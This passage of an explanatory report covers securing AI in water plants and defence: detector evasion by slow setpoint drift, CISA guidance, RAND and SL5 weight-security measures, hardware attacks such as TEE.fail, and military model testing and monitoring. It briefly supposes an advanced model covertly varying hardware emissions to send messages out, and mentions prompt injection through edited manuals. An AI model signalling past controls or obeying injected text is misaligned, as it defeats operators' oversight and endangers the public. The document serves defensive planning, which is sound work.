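An intruder with this much access can often command the controllers directly, without using the model. But the model may make sabotage easier to hide. Staff expect it to change set values every few minutes, so a harmful change would look more normal coming from the model than from an engineer's computer at night. The data behind the model is useful too, and the agencies warn that an attacker could use a central collection of plant data to plan more precise damage. If the model runs in a supplier's cloud and can send set values back, it also creates a new route into the plant.

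No one appears to have publicly confirmed a case of sabotage through a plant's AI model. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that state-backed groups are already mapping control loops, which link a sensor, a controller and a valve. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such systems and so gains from the warning, but a group would need that knowledge to alter a process without being noticed.

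### Why plants are harder to defend than offices

Plant equipment can stay in service for decades, and some older devices no longer get security fixes from their makers. When a fix exists, operators often have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Office security teams normally scan their networks for weak devices, but in a plant, a scan can knock an old controller offline. Standard protective software may not run on a device, may break the device's warranty, or may need a connection to the software's maker that the plant forbids. Older devices also keep few records for investigators to examine.

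Remote access is another weakness that plants can't simply remove. A utility's pumping stations may be spread over a large area, and its suppliers may need to connect to them remotely to diagnose a fault. AI can add to these connections, because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that works only with internet access.

The need for safety limits what defenders can do. Disconnecting a compromised controller, as an office team can do with a computer, might leave a chemical process running with nobody able to adjust it. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office but dangerous if the operator is trying to stop a turbine, so CISA treats emergency access as essential. It also prioritizes signing commands, which proves who sent them, over encrypting them, because encryption can cause delays and an expired certificate could halt operations.

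Plants used to be partly protected by their unusual equipment, which an attacker had to learn about. Security specialists quoted in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think AI has greatly lowered that barrier. But plant devices exchange much the same messages year after year, so an odd one stands out. AI control may make odd messages harder to spot, because a model that keeps adjusting set values makes the traffic less regular.

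### A slow change that a detector misses

Suppose a detector monitors the pressure in a water main, which is normally 5 bar. It sounds an alarm if a reading moves more than 2% in an hour from its last value. An intruder who has read that threshold in the detector's settings raises the set value so that the pressure climbs by 1.5% an hour. After *n* hours, the total rise is

1.015^*n* − 1

| Hour | Pressure without a trip | Rise in the past hour | Total rise | Hourly detector (2%) | Fixed limit (10%) |
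|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.08 bar | 1.5% | 1.5% | No alarm | No trip |
| 4 | 5.31 bar | 1.5% | 6.1% | No alarm | No trip |
| 6 | 5.47 bar | 1.5% | 9.3% | No alarm | No trip |
| 7 | 5.55 bar | 1.5% | 11.0% | No alarm | Trips during this hour |
| 8 | 5.63 bar | 1.5% | 12.6% | No alarm | Already tripped |

The pressure would rise 12.6% in eight hours without triggering the detector, but a separate fixed limit of 5.5 bar, 10% above normal, would stop the pump in the seventh hour.

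The operator could make the detector more sensitive, but that would cause more false alarms. At a plant that checks 1,000 sensors every hour, even a 0.1% false alarm rate gives staff 24 false alarms a day. The operator could instead add a second rule that sounds an alarm when pressure rises more than 5% in four hours. This would catch the intruder in the fourth hour. But an intruder who had also read that rule could slow down to 1.2% an hour and still reach 10% in eight hours. A detector that keeps learning what is normal from recent readings has a similar weakness, because it may come to treat the slow change as normal.

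The fixed limit works at any rate of change because it depends on what the pipe can bear, not on the previous reading. But if the limit is a setting in the same software, the intruder can raise it to 20%, and if it shares a sensor with the detector, a false reading of 5 bar defeats both while the real pressure climbs. An independent safety system therefore needs its own sensor, its own controller and its own way to stop the pump, and it must not take commands from the AI or from the network the AI uses. A spring-loaded relief valve meets the same need without a computer.

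CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems so that an intruder in one can't reach the other. In 2017 intruders used malware called Trisis to tamper with the safety controllers, which are meant to prevent accidents, at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led to the discovery of the malware.

Even an independent safety system can't prevent every kind of harm. The intruder could keep the pressure 9% above normal for months and wear out the pipes, or could trip the limit on purpose and cut off the town's water. An outage is usually much better than a burst main or an explosion, but it may be all a hostile state wants in a crisis.

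### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether the plant has a good reason to use it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The second of these four principles may save the most trouble, because the agencies want operators to check first whether established technology would do the job. In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. If a conventional vibration alarm could meet the same targets, the company would have little reason to accept the extra risk of AI.

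The agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because they can produce plausible but false information. The advice is sound, though the line between making a decision and influencing one isn't always clear. K-water's new assistant is meant to explain another model's choices. If it gave an operator a convincing but wrong reason to accept a low dose, it would affect safety without making the decision itself. It also draws on manuals and technical reports, so someone who could edit those documents could try prompt injection.

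The agencies prefer that a plant send data to an outside AI system rather than let the system reach in to collect it. A plant can enforce this with a data diode, hardware that passes data in only one direction. A supplier's cloud model could then predict that a bearing will fail, but an intruder in the cloud couldn't use the connection to command a pump. The drawback is that a person has to act on the model's predictions, because the model can't control anything through that link either.

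The data can itself be sensitive. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years. A pressure reading soon loses its value, but a model trained on many readings may preserve the plant's patterns of activity for much longer. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that specify where the data goes, whether the supplier may train on it, and whether the operator can switch AI features off. They also warn that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government.

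CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". This advice is hard to apply to systems like K-water's. If the AI made a new decision for each of eight processes every five minutes, one plant would produce 96 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check properly. The agencies recognise that problems can escalate before operators notice, and suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to bring a person in. For example, a waterworks could let the AI vary a dose within a narrow range and require approval for anything outside it, so that an intruder who controlled the AI could push the dose only to the edge of that range.

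A model becomes less accurate as equipment and raw materials change, so the agencies recommend updating it regularly. But plants have good reason to limit changes, and each update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the model. A small utility may be better off with a simple model that needs few updates, even if it saves less money.

### Falling back to manual operation

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and cover AI failure in their emergency plans. Staff also need to practice running the plant without AI, because they can lose the skills to do so if they rely on it. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

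Many plants couldn't run by hand for long. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Respondents were estimating, and some of the other organisations might manage partial manual operation for longer. Still, if a state attacked many utilities at once, they could end up competing for the same repair specialists, and repairs might take more than two days.

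Staff shortages make AI more attractive and manual operation harder. Shin gives population decline as one of K-water's reasons for adopting AI. A waterworks that automates because it can't find operators won't have spare ones to send to the valves in an emergency. For such a plant, conventional controllers that hold the last safe setpoints may be a more useful fallback than manual work, provided the intruder hasn't altered the controllers too. The utility can prepare for such tampering by keeping tested backups of the controllers' programs, together with the licensed software needed to restore them.

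### The April 2026 zero-trust guide

Zero trust means no person or device gets access merely because it is inside the network. Defenders assume that an intruder has got in, check each request, and try to limit how far the intruder can go. CISA published its guide to zero trust in plants jointly with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. It covers operational technology in general, but much of it applies to the dosing example.

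The agencies recommend keeping the plant's account directory entirely separate from the office's, so that a stolen office password does not work in the plant. Remote users should enter through a single well-protected computer, called a jump host, which requires a second proof of identity. Suppliers should have access only during specified maintenance periods. The plant should also divide its network into zones that can keep working if the operator cuts them off from the rest.

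Operators can set access controls for individual data points. For example, they could let the AI server write the coagulant dose but only read the pressure, and give it no access to the safety limits. An intruder who took over the server could still choose a bad dose, so these controls work best with a permitted dose range and an independent safety system.

The guide also advises operators to decide in advance when they would shut down, because such decisions would be hard to make well for the first time during an attack. Stopping the process might cost money but prevent an accident if an intruder were found on the safety network. Operators might reasonably carry on if the intruder were on an engineering computer that was disconnected from everything else.

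### What small utilities can afford

Both documents are voluntary, and the April guide is written mainly for federal bodies. Large North American grid operators must also meet binding security standards, known as NERC CIP, but these don't cover most local distribution networks. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water utilities, then withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

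Cost is a serious obstacle even for willing operators. CISA acknowledges that they may be unable to afford tools that track every device on a plant's network, or separate equipment for testing patches. CISA offers free network-monitoring software called Malcolm, but someone must install it and understand its alerts. A utility with a handful of staff is unlikely to have anyone who can do this, let alone a team to test its AI by attacking it.

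The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, and the coalition wants better funding for poorer operators. The coalition is an industry group with an interest in more security spending, but voluntary advice won't do much for a utility that can't afford to follow it.

Some of the most useful measures are fairly cheap. A small utility can keep AI in an advisory role, use different passwords for the office and the plant, and disconnect suppliers' remote access until someone needs it. It can also check that mechanical relief valves work and practise running the plant by hand for a day each year. Small plants may find this drill easier than large ones do, because their processes are simpler and their staff may still operate some equipment manually.

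Direct AI control is harder to justify at a small waterworks. K-water spent $34.6 million on its system and estimates that it saves about $6.8 million a year. Across 43 plants, the average is roughly $800,000 in installation costs and $160,000 in annual savings per plant. A small waterworks uses less power and fewer chemicals, so it would save less, while many of the costs of protecting the AI would stay the same. Until it can pay for that protection, it would probably do better to leave its valves to conventional controllers.

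## Protecting the weights with isolation, hardware and vetted staff

A small waterworks can avoid most of the risks of AI control by not using it, but a developer or an armed force that depends on a large model has to store the weights where people and machines can use them. RAND's five security levels describe how tightly an owner can restrict that use, and a draft standard from 2026 details what the highest level would involve.

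### From SL1 to SL5

The table gives a few of the measures that each level adds to those below it.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login, so that a stolen password is not enough |
| SL2 | Physical security keys that resist phishing; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems; basic tests by hired attackers |
| SL3 | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme to detect disloyal insiders |
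| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; no personal devices near the weights; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; mathematical proofs that key hardware works as designed |

SL2 mostly means doing ordinary security thoroughly, and it isn't meant to stop insiders. At SL3 the defender assumes the attacker is an insider or already has some unexpected way in. At SL4 the defender also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the model running, so an engineer could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

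RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a leading state may hold many zero-days. An intruder with a 50% chance of getting through each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time and eight layers about 0.4% of the time. These odds hold only if the layers fail independently, and an administrator who controls five of them can remove all five at once.

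The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

Outside estimates put leading developers around the middle of the scale. The security assessments reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier that year, put frontier companies at roughly SL3. IAPS's *After Mythos* described most of these companies as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would put them below SL3.

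According to an older commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic's policy promised that a future tier of security would stop state-level theft, while Google DeepMind's plans went no further than SL4. The commentary described Anthropic's promise as not credible without a more detailed plan. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that advanced government hackers could still defeat its measures, which suggests that the doubt was fair.

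### The SL5 draft standard

In March 2026 a non-profit task force released version 0.1 of a voluntary standard for reaching SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. Senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

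Thiergart and colleagues were thinking of a company whose models do much of its AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model itself than from renting it to customers, so it could accept cutting the model off from the internet. Armed forces are in a similar position, because the users of a classified model are already on a closed network. The full standard will build on the US military's IL6 rules for secret cloud systems, so a secret network should already meet part of it. The draft also covers sabotage, which RAND left out.

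The first measure is a network with no outside connections, which stops an intruder from breaking in or sending the weights out over the internet. Inside this network, the machines that need to read the weights sit in weight enclaves, isolated subnetworks that each occupy a single site. Malware that reached an engineer's workstation on a memory stick could still send questions to the model but couldn't open the weight file.

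Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. These rules stop an intruder from running a program that copies the weights. Researchers and AI agents can still run unreviewed code on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

The network may extend to other sites over encrypted links. Traffic on each link must pass through two encryptors in turn, each from a different manufacturer, so a state that has found or planted a flaw in one must still break the other. The NSA applies a similar "Rule of Two" to commercial equipment that carries classified data. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the protected area run through hardened, alarmed conduit to deter tapping.

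Training data from outside sources goes to a physically separate staging area for screening, to stop poisoned files from reaching the models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### A cap on outgoing data

An intruder who gets past every other defence still has to get the weights out of the enclave. The draft therefore calls for a limit on how fast data can leave, low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The limit has to be in hardware, because intruders who control the servers can switch off a software limit but can't speed up a slow physical link.

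Calculating the cap is simpler than estimating how long it takes to smuggle weights out through chatbot answers, because neither the number of accounts nor the chance of detection matters. The cap is

*R* = *B* / *t*

where *B* is the size in bits of the smallest copy worth stealing and *t* is the number of seconds the theft should take. A model with 1.8 trillion weights, compressed to 1/32 of its size, is 9 × 10¹¹ bits. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. The cap is therefore about 28,500 bits, or 28.5 kilobits, per second, which is roughly the speed of a dial-up modem from the mid-1990s.

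| What the intruder sends | Size | Time at 28.5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 3.6 terabytes | 32 years |
| A copy at 1.15 bits per weight | 259 gigabytes | 2.3 years |
| A copy at 1/32 of full size | 112.5 gigabytes | 1 year |
| A copy at 0.1 bits per weight, if one that small would work | 22.5 gigabytes | 73 days |
| A compact language model with 7 billion weights | 3.5 gigabytes | 11 days |
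| A recognition model for a drone | 50 megabytes | 3.9 hours |
| A 256-bit decryption key | 32 bytes | Less than a hundredth of a second |

A sensible target is to make stealing a large model's weights take a year. By then, the copy's abilities would be worth little, although attackers could still use it to find the blind spots of a model in service.

The same cap would let about 10,000 people each receive ten pages of text a day if they spread their use evenly over 24 hours, or about 3,400 if they all worked the same eight hours. That may be enough for a headquarters, but a public chatbot with 100 million users would need about 10,000 times as much. RAND's specialists disagreed sharply about such limits, perhaps because they had different kinds of service in mind. Some thought the limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive.

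An owner can get more use out of the allowance by keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer, or by summarising results before they leave. Adding enclaves would serve more people but weaken the protection, because an intruder who got into ten of them could take a tenth of the model from each and have all of it in about five weeks instead of a year.

Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap. They assume the model is much larger than the useful output that has to leave the enclave, and call for other controls where it isn't. Recognition models, small sets of tuned weights and keys are too small for that assumption to hold.

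### Buildings and shielded racks

Everything on the SL5 network would be in Red Zones, rooms built to some of the rules for facilities that handle highly classified US intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and soundproofing keeps people outside from overhearing conversations. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so an intruder can't slip in behind an employee. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, and within 15 if it is locked away.

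Red Zones have filtered power supplies and shielding against radio signals, which are meant to stop side-channel attacks by people outside the room. In the enclaves, the servers also sit in metal racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The racks add protection against someone inside the room with a receiver. Thiergart and colleagues also mention that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. They leave open whether a cheaper rack with less shielding would be enough.

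Certification may be a bigger weakness than the construction rules. A government body approves rooms for classified intelligence, but under the draft a company's own security chief or site manager would approve its Red Zones. The task force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. A military site could use the government's existing approval process.

### Vetting and two-person rules

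Physical barriers and encryption don't stop employees who have authorized access, so the draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the weights and critical systems. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, investigators interview them and their references, and they must give notice of travel. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

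Staff vetting makes it harder for a foreign service to place an agent or exploit an employee's debts. Two-person rules limit the damage if vetting fails. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian.

Suppose one custodian in 100 secretly works for a foreign government. If custodians were paired at random, both would be disloyal in only about one pairing in 10,000. But a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit two people who often work together, so security managers rotate the pairs.

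Private vetting has serious limits. A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts, laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors staff, and it is unclear how to check foreign nationals to the same standard. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends regular checks of finances, foreign contacts and behaviour, but warns that excessive rules can slow research and put off talented people.

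A defence department can use government security clearances to vet staff who handle its own copy of a model. Clearances help, but Edward Snowden held one when he took a large number of files from the NSA in 2013.

### Models that leave the building

A drone has no guards or mantraps, and a cap on its radio link wouldn't protect a 50-megabyte model for even a working day. Its owner has to make the weights hard to read even after an enemy has the drone.

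The usual method is to encrypt the weights and keep the key in a protected part of a chip. If sensors around that part detect signs of interference, such as a broken wire in a surrounding mesh, an unusual voltage or extreme cold, the chip erases the key. The encrypted file is useless without the key, and erasing a 32-byte key is much faster than erasing the model.

This kind of tamper response needs power, so a drone has to carry a small backup battery or keep the key only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Ground crew can load a fresh key before each flight so that no permanent key is left in the wreck. The sensors need to be sensitive enough to detect a patient attacker in a laboratory, but not so sensitive that a hard landing wipes a working drone's model.

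Existing standards don't settle how strong the protection must be. Gekker and colleagues point out that FIPS 140-3, the main US standard for security hardware, wasn't written specifically to resist leading states. They cite industry estimates that hardware able to resist them would take 18 months to four years to develop. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection wherever a chip handles unencrypted weights, but leaves the choice of mechanism to the owner.

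An army that loses many drones should expect the enemy to eventually extract a model from one. It can limit the harm by giving each drone only the model it needs, and by regularly replacing models with versions trained differently enough to have different blind spots.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption normally protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. But a chip has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and the software that manages the computer could then read them. Confidential computing uses hardware to block that software from accessing the memory in use. This is meant to stop an intruder who controls the operating system, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, from reading the weights.

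Before sending a chip the key to the weights, the owner needs to know that the chip is genuine and correctly set up. Attestation provides that check:

1. The manufacturer embeds a secret identity key in the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. The chip signs the hashes, using keys that its hardware protects, and sends them to the owner's key server.
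4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list. If they match, it releases the key to the weights.
5. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant memory and decrypts the weights there.

RAND's specialists strongly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use. Chip makers and cloud companies now sell it, and Gekker and colleagues describe joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites studies showing that it adds roughly 10–20% to response times, and reports that most models still run without it.

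Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that protection can undermine the AI chip's too. They also note that manufacturers don't promise their chips will resist physical attacks. Jain and colleagues add that these chips restrict access to their main memory but don't encrypt it, because decrypting the weights at every step would be too slow. Someone who could read the memory hardware directly would see the weights unencrypted.

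A compromised host could also steal the weights using only approved operations. Copying a block of numbers and returning a result may each be harmless, but the host could request such operations in an order that sends out the weights piece by piece. To prevent this, a chip could refuse any sequence that isn't on an approved list, as a research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the owner could allow only large, ready-made programs that someone has checked as a whole.

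Academic researchers showed in autumn 2025 that this hardware can be physically attacked with equipment costing from about $50 to $1,000. In attacks such as Battering RAM and TEE.fail, a device placed between a server's processor and its memory defeated Intel and AMD protections. TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys and showed that an attacker could use them to make an unprotected Nvidia system appear protected. The owner's key server would then give that system the key to the weights. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks.

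Confidential computing suits a server in a guarded building, where the more likely threat is a remote intruder or an administrator without physical access. It gives much less assurance in a command vehicle that the enemy might capture.

### Scrambling and marking the weights

CloakLM is a software defence against attackers who can read a chip's memory or connections from outside the software that runs the model. These attackers see only raw numbers, but they can easily work out where each layer begins because standard AI software stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a regular order. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an earlier study in which researchers perfectly reconstructed neural networks just by recording traffic between a processor and a graphics chip.

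CloakLM slows and reshapes that traffic, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and scatters them across the physical memory. The software running the model keeps a map of their locations. In tests by Jain and colleagues, LLaMA and Qwen models ran at close to normal speed with CloakLM, which needs no new hardware.

The map is the weak point because an intruder who takes over the server's operating system can read it and put the weights back in order. CloakLM therefore does nothing against the kind of break-in that most weight thefts would involve. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their goal as making theft more expensive, not keeping the weights secret. CloakLM would be a useful extra layer on rented hardware, but a state could afford a lot of computing to reassemble a scrambled copy.

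Experiments by Brown and colleagues give another reason for caution about scrambling. They tested a defence that regularly transforms some of the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same but pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker could undo much of this with a standard matrix calculation. A few dozen steps of extra training got a single layer working again. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

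Brown and colleagues had better results with forensic watermarks, which help an owner trace a stolen copy but don't prevent theft. They encoded 128 bits of information, such as the time and the data centre, as tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. This took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 chip. After they trained the model further, on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

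They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size would also change them much more than light training does, and might destroy the mark. To find the mark, the owner needs to examine the stolen weights, which a foreign intelligence service may never let out of its buildings. Even so, marking takes only a tenth of a second per copy, so there is little reason not to give each copy a different mark. If a copy then turned up on a captured computer, investigators could tell whether it came from the developer, a contractor or a particular military site.

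### A module that never releases the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module as a stronger alternative to confidential computing. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. It would have no operating system and accept only a few fixed commands, such as a request to run the model on some text. A compromised host computer couldn't make it copy its memory, because no such command would exist.

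Banks already use sealed modules to protect encryption keys, but those perform fairly simple operations. A module for model weights would need the power of a full AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case, and its designers would have to remove heat without giving an attacker a way in. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming to keep the loss of speed below 10%, and think a finished product is probably several years away. The module would still have to output the model's answers, so it couldn't prevent distillation, in which an attacker uses those answers to train another model.

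Some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, and disclose that they could profit from some of their paper's recommendations. But the case for the module has independent support. RAND had already called for similar devices in 2024, and the physical attacks of 2025 exposed the weakness that the module is meant to fix.

### Objections and the task force's replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. In a 2025 proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, the American think tank IFP estimated that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. It also judged that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a leading state. A company that pays for such protection on its own may fall behind rivals that don't. It also bears only part of the harm from a successful attack. For example, a backdoor planted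 for use in a war wouldn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

IFP therefore wants government to pay for much of the work, starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. That would suit armed forces, since they mostly run models that others have trained, but it would leave the developer's original copy less protected.

Strict isolation would also slow research, because staff would have to travel to a Red Zone and have code tested and signed before it could access the weights. Thiergart and colleagues reply that most experiments could run outside the enclaves. The broader reply is that companies should prepare for SL5 now without necessarily adopting it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says it aims for companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. IFP similarly argues that having the tools ready doesn't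 in itself slow anyone down.

Training one model across several sites would be harder still. Sites that train a model together normally exchange updates over fast links, but the draft doesn't allow enclaves to connect directly. One full set of updates for a model with 1.8 trillion weights could be as large as the model itself, and a set that size would take 32 years to send at 28.5 kilobits per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted drives between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative and ask for better ones. They say they might change the rule if someone showed that long-distance links could be secure. For now, a developer that follows the draft would probably have to train its most sensitive models at a single site.

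The task force largely concedes the objection about private vetting. It considers its five levels the best a company can do alone, and suggests that adequate vetting may require classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

Some of RAND's specialists doubted that any network could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Nobody can currently test this in the open. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial team can fully imitate such an attacker, and IFP wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out realistic attacks every quarter. But SL5 could be worthwhile even if it sometimes failed. Even the most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so forcing a state to use one on a single model would protect many other targets.

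Timing may be the hardest problem for the plan to prepare now and decide later. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but it thinks that on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before SL5 is in place. Secure buildings and chips take years to produce, so a company that hasn't ordered them can't switch to SL5 in six months. Switching also wouldn't recover weights that a state had already copied.

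## How defence departments test, approve and oversee models

Armed forces already use commercial models without SL5 protection, so officials have to decide whether suppliers' current security is good enough. In the United States, several offices share that decision, and most follow procedures that predate language models. Those procedures produce good evidence about companies, buildings and servers, but much less about what a model will do.

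### One model's route to military use

The best-documented example is Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national-security customers, because a lawsuit made its history public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The US defence department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

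The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In such a review, investigators examine who owns and controls a company, whether foreigners could influence it, and whether its key managers can hold clearances, but they learn almost nothing about its model.

Contractors must also protect government information on their own computers. The department checks this through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. A company that handles sensitive unclassified data typically has to meet 110 requirements on matters such as passwords, logging and encryption. But the weights of a commercial model belong to the developer and aren't government information, so a company could in principle hold a certificate while guarding its weights poorly.

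Cloud accreditation comes next. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government-wide scheme for approving cloud services, and for the department's IL4 and IL5 workloads. For such approval, an independent assessor checks several hundred security controls, scans for known flaws and tries to break in. The assessor would want proof that only authorised staff can replace the model file, but wouldn't normally test whether the model follows instructions hidden in an intelligence report.

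Before a system can run on a government network, it needs an authorization to operate (ATO), in which a responsible official formally accepts the remaining risk of using it for a particular purpose. The official receives a description of the system and its protections, an assessor's findings, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. An ATO doesn't certify that the system is safe. Many ATOs last up to three years, which is a long time for a language model, although the department has been moving towards continuous authorization, under which approval depends on constant monitoring. When a model runs inside a larger system such as Maven, the official may be accepting the risk of the whole system, of which the model is only one part.

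### Testing the model itself

Each time Anthropic supplied a new Claude model, cloud providers and the department tested its security and evaluated it before approving it for operations. The testers gave it prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations, which makes them more credible than a developer's own evaluations.

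A clean result still leaves room for a lot of errors. If a model fails on a share *r* of prompts, and testers try *n* independent prompts, the chance that they see no failure is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

If testers try *n* prompts without a serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 prompts, that is about one in 1,000. But if the half a million people who use GenAI.mil almost daily each sent ten prompts a day, that rate would allow up to 5,000 serious errors a day. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will ask and that no enemy is choosing the inputs.

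Red teams search for failures that ordinary test samples miss. In a pilot exercise that the department reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in chatbots intended for military medicine, producing over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. The findings help developers fix particular problems, but they don't give a failure rate, because the participants were deliberately looking for faults. A foreign intelligence service would also try different methods from those the medical staff used. DARPA's SABER programme should eventually provide better evidence about how battlefield systems perform under attack.

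### What can change after approval

A deployed copy of Claude Gov doesn't learn from its users, because its weights stay fixed. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Updating the model means replacing all of it with a newly trained one. But the system around the weights can still start behaving differently.

| What changes | Does the model file change? | Possible effect |
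|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies a new version | Yes | It writes better code but follows hidden instructions more readily |
| Administrators edit the model's standing instructions | No | Summaries start to omit reports from less reliable sources |
| Staff connect a new tool or collection of documents | No | A model that could only write summaries can now send messages |
| Users find a new task for it | No | A model that testers tried on logistics paperwork now summarises intercepted messages |
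| The enemy changes its equipment | No | New netting lowers a recognition model's scores |

Checking the signature on the model file would reveal changes to that file, but not to the model's instructions, tools or documents. A department that reopens an approval only when the software changes would miss most of these other changes too. It could instead rerun a fixed set of tests on a schedule and after any change to the instructions, tools or documents. The set has to be large, because a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% could be chance on 1,000 prompts but almost certainly isn't on 10,000. Testers also need some fresh prompts each time, in case a developer has tuned the model to the old ones.

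Monitoring is harder on a military network than on a commercial service. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. This keeps classified prompts away from the developer, but the people who know the model best learn how it fails in use only if the department tells them.

### The fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress tried to close some of these gaps in the defence act of 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address malicious code in model files, tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring throughout a system's life. The list of threats isn't exhaustive, but it notably leaves out camouflage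 and printed patches.

The same section requires a report to the armed services committees on how well current practice works. Among other things, the report must assess the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation, and from models made by companies in "foreign countries of concern".

Section 1513 covers contractors and may be the more important of the two for protecting weights. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must develop a security framework that addresses insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and then write it into its contracting rules. The framework should build on CMMC where feasible but, unlike CMMC, it explicitly covers model weights, along with training data, source code and the software that evaluates a model. It would apply to companies that develop, store or host models.

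The strictest requirements apply to the most capable models and must protect them to a similar level as national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. The SL5 draft starts from close to the same level. But Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against the disadvantages of slowing AI development, so officials have considerable freedom to choose weaker requirements.

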